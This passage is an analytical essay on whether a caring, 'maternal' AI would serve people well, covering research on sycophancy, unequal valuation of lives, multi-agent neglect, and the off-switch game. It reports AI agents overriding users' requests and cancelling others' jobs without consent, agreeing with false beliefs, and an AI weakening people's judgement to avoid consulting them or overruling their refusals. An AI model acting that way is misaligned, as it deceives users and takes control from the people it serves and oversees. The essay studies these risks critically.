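Parental care is encouraging evidence for Byrnes's optimist because it shows that extreme inequality of power doesn't by itself destroy care. A mother mouse has nearly complete power over her newborn pup, and she looks after it anyway. The pup can't punish her, and no other mouse checks whether she feeds it. Over many generations, parents that neglected their young left fewer descendants, but the mother doesn't know that.

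However, no animal has ever had the switch Hinton imagines for turning off its own maternal instinct. A mother mouse has a working brain circuit for killing pups, and her pups are safe partly because she can't rewire her own brain. Selection only had to produce mothers that cared for their young, whether or not they would have chosen to keep caring if they could stop. So we can learn very little from animals about whether a caregiver would refuse to change itself, which part of Hinton's argument depends on.

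Parental care also tends to end. Some of its limits depend on kinship or on the help available, but even a devoted mother usually stops feeding her young once they can feed themselves, when continued care would do them little good. In the earlier model of begging, as a chick's need falls from 5 to 1, the best amount of food for its mother to give falls from 25 units to 1.

Hinton expects the gap in ability between people and a superintelligent AI to widen, so people would not outgrow their dependence as children do. An AI that cared for people for as long as they needed it would have no reason to stop. But if its care faded at signs of maturity, it might hardly start, because adults can already feed themselves, talk and argue back. The nearest human case to what Hinton wants may be parents who look after a severely disabled son or daughter for fifty years, though even they grow old and need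 help themselves.

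## Could an AI's care leave people out or settle on something else?

An AI could care strongly and permanently but for the wrong recipients. It might leave some people out, as a male langur tolerates some infants and attacks others. Or it might care for something other than a person, as a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. Byrnes calls the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. By "false" he means only different from what the designers hoped for, which leaves open who deserves care.

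### Failing to notice people

In Byrnes's account, people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably lead us to sympathise with our families but not with bacteria. People and cultures differ on the cases in between, and some people care about the feelings of flies. The boundary can also move. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because their friends do.

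Engineers could give an AI similar detectors, but AI does much of its work for people it never sees or hears. A patient may appear only as a row in a table, with no face or voice to trigger a detector.

People also have a motive to overlook someone's suffering, as Byrnes discusses in *Social drives 1*, an essay on compassion and dehumanisation. Sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant, and we can end that feeling by helping or by no longer thinking of the person as someone with feelings. Byrnes believes that we constantly choose between empathising with people and shutting them out, mostly without noticing, and that the choice depends largely on which feels better.

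Suppose an AI loses 8 points if it keeps attending to a suffering person without helping, 5 points for the effort of helping, which would end the suffering, and 1 point if it turns its attention elsewhere. The AI does best to look away. Stronger sympathy wouldn't change this, because even if the AI lost 80 points for attending without helping, it would still lose 5 by helping and 1 by looking away.

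An experiment led by the psychologist Daryl Cameron suggests that people do something similar. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort*, participants who expected empathy with a stigmatised person to be exhausting tended to dehumanise that person. The effect disappeared when researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring and rewarding. Engineers could also try to prevent an AI from looking away by tracking people's needs in a part of the system that the AI can't alter.

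### Unequal weights on people's lives

An AI can notice everyone and still count some people for less. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this by repeatedly asking models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve to the value that a model's choices implied:

U(N) = a ln N + b

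Here N is the number of lives saved. If *a* is the same for two countries, the number of lives in country 1 that the model treats as equal to one life in country 2 is

e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

When *a* is 1, a difference of 2.3 between the two values of *b* makes ten lives in one country equal to one in the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

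*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models. Only one, Grok 4 Fast, was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

The sizes of these differences are much less certain than their existence. A critic who reran part of the original experiment argued that models may have taken the question to be about which news was better rather than whom to save. When the critic spelled out that the people in the other option would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and the rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The study's first author replied that the original question was deliberately about news, but that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to equality.

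The task a model is given also affects how it weighs outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. A developer who tests a model in one setting therefore learns only a little about how it will weigh lives in another.

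Some unequal treatment may be fair. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models set different compensation for an hour's delay in different countries, and pointed out that wages, living costs and the losses from a delay differ too. People could still find it unfair to put different prices on human time. Valuing lives differently is much harder to justify in this way.

It isn't clear how far these rankings affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) found consistent rankings of religions, countries, animals and policies in seven models. They then asked each model for essays, translations and other writing, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. AI judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers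 instead urged a model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it.

Zhou and Ackerman give good reason to doubt that a model will write a worse essay when the prize helps people it ranks low. Their result is less reassuring about an AI that decides where to send an ambulance, because choosing between people is then the task itself, as it was in the questions Mazeika and colleagues asked.

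### When every agent leaves it to another

A group of AI agents can neglect people even if each agent would have helped them on its own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Missing a case meant the patient died. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The models couldn't meet both goals, so they had to decide how far to sacrifice each.

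Software from a single agent caught more cases than software from a team of one manager and eight programmers. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. But capability doesn't reliably make teams worse. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

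Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix it after discovering this. Across all the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

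Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down what safety required. A mother alone with her baby has that kind of responsibility by default, since she can't assume someone else is feeding it.

Those agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each user a separate agent. In one simulation, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic. An agent could fit a patient in only by moving someone's routine appointment, and then had to rebook that person. When information about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, a single Claude Opus 5 coordinator acting for everyone succeeded 84.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for separate agents that could message each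 other. With GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 92.6% and 56.9%.

Missing information explains only part of this. For 80% of the patients the Opus 5 team failed in those scenarios, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the team still didn't book the patient in time. The agents often offered a later day to avoid displacing a routine patient. Clear instructions to find urgent patients a same-day visit and to act on what relatives and other callers reported raised the team's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%.

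Separate agents also overrode other users. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, agents arranging shared meals and trips made at least one change that went against a user's request. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received a message about the request, but in a third to a half of runs it placed the order before reading the message. Blocking orders until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the runs that Opus 5 teams had previously failed.

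### Care captured by something else

Byrnes worries that an AI might spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears instead of on people. Photographs, cartoons and simulated people raise the same problem, since a detector for faces or voices may respond to them too. People who grow up with photographs learn that a picture can't suffer, and an AI could probably learn this too.

Animals and other AI systems are harder cases because they may have welfare of their own. Byrnes leans towards tuning an AI to care about people alone and letting animals benefit from people's concern for them. He accepts that if one AI came to control the future, whatever its designers had left out of its values might be left out permanently.

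There is some evidence that models already give weight to AI systems. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued other AIs' wellbeing above that of some people, and its own above that of a middle-class American. One critic questioned whether this showed selfishness. In a small test, the related model GPT-4o-mini gave much more weight to healthy years of life for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may not have taken "you" alone to mean an AI.

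A more capable AI should make fewer mistakes about what counts as a person, but it could also deliberately create beings that satisfied its care better than people do. One reader of the caring-drive essay compared this to pets, which satisfy some of the same desires as children, cost less and stay childlike for longer. Selective breeding has already made pets better substitutes for children. An AI with much better technology could go further and replace people with beings that satisfied its drive more efficiently. Its motives wouldn't have to change, just as people's brains didn't have to change for them to prefer ice cream to healthier food.

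The essay's author replied that a pet may be enough for someone until they have a child, but that afterwards it is very hard to persuade a loving mother to accept a deal that makes her child suffer, or to abandon the child for a cuter toy. The reader agreed that attachment is hard to undo, but pointed out that people become just as attached to their pets and will spend almost any amount on them. The reader expected that parents would favour pets over their human children once pets no longer had faults such as fouling the floor and scratching the furniture.

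Attachment does seem to be a good defence for recipients the AI is already attached to. Suppose an AI could look after a hundred artificial beings with the resources that one person needs, and caring for any one of them was as satisfying as caring for the person. An AI that sought that satisfaction would choose the artificial beings, but one attached to the person would not, just as a mother would not trade her baby for a hundred others.

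But this defence doesn't extend to people who haven't been born yet. An AI devoted to everyone alive today could keep them all safe and then prefer its own creations to the next generation. Attachment to particular people can also leave out strangers. Balogh found that networks that had learned about people by name often failed a newcomer. Concern for people in general would cover strangers and future generations, but the AI would need a rule for what counts as a person, and a being that takes fewer resources than a human might satisfy that rule.

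### How strict should the test be?

People can also feign distress to get a caring AI to do things it should refuse. Like a reed warbler that finds a strange egg in its nest, the AI has to decide how suspicious to be.

Suppose that 900 people and 100 impostors, such as automated accounts posing as people, ask an AI for help. It estimates how likely each one is to be a person and helps those above some threshold. With invented error rates, three thresholds might give these results:

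| Test | People helped | People turned away | Impostors helped | Impostors turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 891 | 9 | 60 | 40 |
| Moderate | 855 | 45 | 20 | 80 |
| Strict | 720 | 180 | 2 | 98 |

Moving from the lenient test to the moderate one excludes 40 more impostors and 36 more people. That is worthwhile only if helping an impostor does at least 0.9 times as much harm as turning away a person. Moving from the moderate test to the strict one excludes 18 more impostors but 135 more people, so it is worthwhile only if helping an impostor does at least 7.5 times as much harm as turning away a person.

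Now suppose there are 9,000 impostors instead of 100. The strict test turns away the same 135 extra people, but it stops an extra 1,620 impostors. The strict test is now worthwhile even if helping an impostor does only a twelfth as much harm as turning away a person. Software is easy to copy, so impostors could multiply and make it increasingly hard for people who have nothing to do with them to get help.

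A better test could reduce both errors at once, though it would probably still work worst for people unlike those its designers tried it on. The AI could also vary the test with the request. Giving first-aid advice to an automated account wastes very little, so the AI needn't check who is asking, but it has more reason to check before it sends money.

### What scarcity brings back

An engineer who copied parental care could leave out desertion and infanticide. The caring-drive essay proposes leaving out triage among offspring as well, because evolution was ruthless only where resources were limited.

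But an AI will often have limited resources to work with too. The clinic had no free appointments, and the sepsis software couldn't stay within its budget and still catch nearly every case. Developers can run many copies of an AI at once, so its attention may be less scarce than a parent's, but the copies can't supply more hospital beds or donor organs.

What the engineer can change is the rule for sharing. Take the healthy and sickly chicks from the earlier example, which get benefits of 10√x and 2√x from x units of food, and divide 26 units between them:

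| Rule | Food for the healthy chick | Food for the sickly chick | Benefit to the healthy chick | Benefit to the sickly chick | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 25 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Equal food | 13 | 13 | 36.1 | 7.2 | 43.3 |
| Equal benefit | 1 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If benefit means surviving offspring, selection favours dividing food between the healthy and sickly chicks so that their total benefit is greatest. An engineer could choose a different rule, but giving the chicks equal benefit reduces that total by more than half, and giving them equal food leaves the sickly chick with a fifth of the healthy one's benefit. Someone who cared equally about both chicks could defend any of these three rules.

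AI models already differ in how they share scarce resources. In another simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario. In groups of four, Opus 5 agents spread the results more evenly among users than GPT agents did.

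## Would an AI that answers people's requests serve their needs and leave them a say?

Even when there is enough for everyone, an AI has to work out what would do a person good, mostly from what the person asks for. A chick's begging may stay honest if exaggerating harms the chick, but a request to an AI takes only a few seconds to type. Asking for praise of a business plan takes no more effort than asking what is wrong with it.

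People usually have less reason than chicks to exaggerate, because answering one person rarely deprives another. But people can honestly ask for the wrong thing. The psychologist Alison Gopnik writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that she had to turn off the internet to finish her column. Scrolling through bad news makes her miserable, but she finds it hard to stop. An AI that treated every swipe as a request would keep showing her bad news.

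Approval is no better a guide, since people may like an answer only because it was pleasant to read.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when developers make a model sound kinder. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite a chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people, making them warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, which is a simple form of character training.

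The researchers gave the original and warm models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four tasks, and how much worse depended on what else the user had written.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
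|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question, with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, with a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

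Any further training might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less willing to contradict people. The researchers suggest that people often avoid contradicting others when they want to be kind, and that models learn the two habits together from human writing.

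The warm models made mistakes most often with people who were sad or mistaken. Someone who is sad and wrong about the dose of a medicine still needs the right dose, and a model that responds to their sadness by agreeing with them leaves that need unmet.

The experiment used older models, the newest from 2024, and questions with clear answers, unlike most personal problems. It shows that making a model warmer can reduce its accuracy, but it doesn't show that every way of doing so will, and the researchers don't claim that. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

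### What agreement does to people

A model that agrees too readily can change what people think of their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

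In one experiment, 800 people in the United States discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those whose AI agreed with them rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose AI did not, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments with invented conflicts. In one of these, it made no significant difference whether the reply sounded friendly or mechanical. The AI's agreement, rather than its tone, seems to have shifted people's judgement, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build an AI that is both kind and honest.

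The researchers measured what participants said they would do, and some participants may have apologised anyway. But participants trusted the agreeable AI more and were keener to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for effects that build up over time. They assigned 1,364 people to an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This group also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, although they spent as much time with others.

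The difference is small, and satisfaction wasn't one of the study's main measures. The explanation is that people with the agreeable AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and the narrower that gap was, the less satisfied they were with those people. A friend has to make an effort to understand, and sometimes disagrees. An earlier experiment in the same paper found that after talking to an agreeable AI, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend or partner understand them.

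When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without being told which was which, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the one that agreed with them. People in this group tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. If developers keep the models that people like, as dog breeders kept friendly dogs, the models will probably agree with people more than is good for them.

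### Handing over judgement

People also let AI make decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to sort 1.5 million conversations people had with it during a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

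Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few immediately regretted it and said the message didn't sound like them. Others consulted Claude about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

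Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with at least a moderate risk of any of the three kinds got more approval than average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values, since many of these people said they regretted it. But it stayed above average when there were signs that someone had come to believe something false, because most of these people still believed it.

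This is strong evidence that approval can't be used to measure welfare. If an AI misleads someone completely, that person sees no reason to complain. However, people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to get an AI to take over the user's judgement. The answers it chose did so about as often as answers picked at random. The preference model was probably better than raw approval would have been, but it gave people hardly any protection.

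### Deferring because the person knows more

An AI might also consult people because they know something it doesn't. In what researchers call an assistance game, the AI's goal is to get a person what she really wants, but it doesn't know what that is. It treats what she says and does, including her approval, as evidence of what she wants rather than as the goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very simple case in which an AI with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the AI off.

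Take an AI that is handling a woman's search for work and is about to accept a job for her. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the job would be worth 10 units to her. But the job is far from her father, and there is a 40% chance that she minds this so much that taking it would cost her 10 units. She knows which is true. The AI's options are worth:

accept at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

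ask and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If a person always chooses what is best for her, she will stop an AI only when its plan is bad for her. An AI that wants what is good for her therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a rule telling it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an AI never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does better whenever it thinks the plan could be good or bad for her.

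The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes surer of what she wants, and people also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time:

| AI's confidence in the plan | Accept at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If *p* is the AI's confidence and *e* is how often she errs, asking is worth 10(p − e) and accepting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Asking is better when

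1 − p > e

The AI asks her when it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is. At 99% confidence, it would rather not ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. In this model too, the AI has less reason to wait when it is confident and the person is unreliable. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the toddler "a big red off switch". This case is like that of the mother at the road, and a much more capable AI might come to see most adults as it would see a toddler.

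Later papers relaxed the assumptions, but this problem remained. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the AI will do for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon treat the person's instructions as signals, much as biologists treat begging. They show that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

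How long that uncertainty lasts depends on what the AI is uncertain about. It might learn so much medicine that no doctor could teach it anything, and still not know whether a patient would prefer two years at home or four in hospital. People's wishes also change, so what it learned about the patient last year may be out of date. Even a very capable AI could therefore have a reason to keep asking people what they want.

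But an AI could weaken its reason to consult people by weakening their judgement. If it is 80% sure of a plan, it will consult someone who errs 10% of the time but not someone who errs 25% of the time. People will probably err more often if they have got out of the habit of deciding things or if the AI has talked them into a false belief.

In the game, people's say also matters only as a source of information. But most adults want to choose their own job even if someone wiser would choose better. Engineers could account for this by counting it as a harm when the AI decides without asking. In the last row of the table, the AI would ask if being bypassed harmed the woman by more than 0.9 units. Somebody would still have to set the size of this harm, which would have to be low enough for the AI to carry a toddler away from a road and high enough to stop it accepting jobs for adults.

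### Care that aims at independence

For Gopnik, being a parent means turning someone who can't make their own decisions into someone who can. A father caring for a baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, rather than striking a bargain with it. Good caregivers pass on their values, but they also give children a safe place to explore, and the children may end up rejecting those values. Teachers and therapists have to find a similar balance between guiding people and leaving them free.

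Gopnik treats people as the parent and AI as the child, while Hinton does the reverse. But her standard can also be applied to an AI caregiver, in which case we should judge it partly by what people can do without its help.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will gradually lose the knowledge they need to run their own civilisation. He compares them to passengers on a cruise ship that machines run. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks we could lose something more basic, the ability to care about anything. Rousse breaks this ability down into four skills:

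- noticing that something matters before working out what use it is
- putting a vague concern into words that others can understand
- committing to a person or project without a guarantee that it will work out
- making requests and promises, and putting things right when they go wrong

All four skills need practice, and an AI that makes life smoother can take away chances to practice them. Someone who has an AI write an apology may never work out what they are sorry for. Rousse wants developers to move away from AI that caters to people by giving them what they ask for, and toward AI that helps them use these skills.

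Rousse also draws on the writer Brian Christian, who points out that a caregiver often goes against what someone wants now for the sake of their wider good. In this view, an AI that enfeebles people is like a parent who spoils a child.

Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but the people who regretted sending Claude's messages fit it well. The three-week study found that people with the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as before, but three weeks is too short to show whether a skill is fading. Some skills also aren't worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A person who hands their tax return to an AI may have more time for what they care about, and an AI that made them do it themselves, for their own good, would be bullying them. Rousse's argument is most convincing for work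 through which people find out what they think and what they owe each other.

### When care turns into control

A mother of two criticised Hinton's proposal in an essay on an online forum. She writes that she loves her children but also has bills, deadlines and a life of her own, and that on some nights exhaustion replaces the instinct to care. From what she has seen, maternal instinct is a powerful phase that should eventually give way to mutual respect. When it goes on too long, she argues, some mothers keep submitting to demanding adult children, while others disguise domination as care.

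An AI could fail like the mother who submits, by agreeing with everything people say. It could also fail like the mother who dominates, by managing their lives for them, perhaps with sincere concern for their welfare.

One reader replied that mothers run out of patience because they get tired and want other things, and that an AI needn't do either. This is a fair answer to the worry that care wanes, but it makes the worry about domination worse. A mother has reasons to let her children go because she gets tired and has a life of her own, and an AI that never tired of looking after people would lack these reasons. Another reader thought that even if Hinton's proposal worked, it would keep people as infants, which seemed a poor way for our species to spend its whole future.

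Care and manipulation can also look alike to the person receiving them. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, recalls Hinton's warning that a superintelligent AI could control people the way an adult controls a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. A loving mother gives her child sweets too, and the child can't tell from the sweets alone whether they are meant as care or manipulation. A person whose AI flatters them might not be able to tell either. Boran would rather rely on governance and accountability than on anything like motherhood.

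### If people never outgrow the AI

Parents can usually defend overruling a small child in two ways. The child will one day be able to judge the decision and will probably agree with it, as most adults are glad their parents had them vaccinated. The overruling also ends when the child grows up.

If people never outgrew the AI, it could go on overruling them indefinitely. Their later agreement with its decisions would also count for less, because the AI would have helped shape who they had become. Most of the people whose false beliefs Claude had reinforced were still pleased with it.

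A reader of another online essay suggested a stricter test, in which an AI should overrule someone only if she would end up agreeing with its decision both if it overruled her and if it didn't. This is an improvement because one of those two judgments would come from someone the AI hadn't interfered with. But only one of the two situations can happen, so the AI would have to predict what she would say in the other, and would be judging whether its own decision was justified. The reader wanted it to be very sure before it acted.

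But people can grow up without becoming as capable as their parents. A patient may never know as much as her surgeon, yet she can still refuse the operation. So people could be far less capable than an AI without being like children to it, as long as they could refuse what it offered.

A patient's refusal counts partly because hospital rules, courts and other doctors support it. If an AI were more capable than all of these together, a refusal would count only if the AI chose to yield to it. Even a caregiver that cares a great deal may not yield. An AI that cared about people and also valued their right to refuse might do so, but its developers would have to aim for both the care and the respect for refusal.

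*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an AI to refuse requests without taking charge. It distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that someone else imposes on them. For example, a man who gambles might ask his AI one morning to block betting sites after midnight. At 1 a.m. he asks it to unblock them, and it refuses. The AI is overruling him, but it is following his own earlier instructions, which he can change the next morning.

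This seems the best available answer for adults who know their own weaknesses. It does less for people who don't ask for such guidance, and there could be many of them, since most people in the experiment preferred the agreeable AI. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want an AI that simply follows instructions. A toddler can't consent to this kind of guidance, and someone with severe dementia may no longer be able to.

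### Is dependence better than replacement?

Hinton's answer to all these objections, quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, is that being parented by AI is "the only good outcome" because the alternative is being replaced. If those were the only two possibilities, it would be hard to disagree with him. People who depended on a protective AI would be alive, might be happy, and could perhaps win more say later. Even one critic in the discussion of the mother's essay would feel much better about our prospects if anybody knew how to do what Hinton suggests.

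However, the defence shows only that overbearing care is better than no care. It doesn't give developers a reason to settle for overbearing care if they could train an AI that asks when it is unsure, disagrees when it should and accepts a refusal. Such an AI would usually protect people about as well, but it would do worse when they refused something they badly needed, such as a vaccine in a deadly pandemic. Anyone who expects many such disasters therefore has a reason to prefer an AI that overrules people.

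An AI that overrules people's refusals is probably more dangerous than one that accepts them. Accepting refusals may let people harm themselves, but those who survive can learn from it and decide differently next time. People can't stop an AI that overrules them, even when it is wrong about what is good for them.
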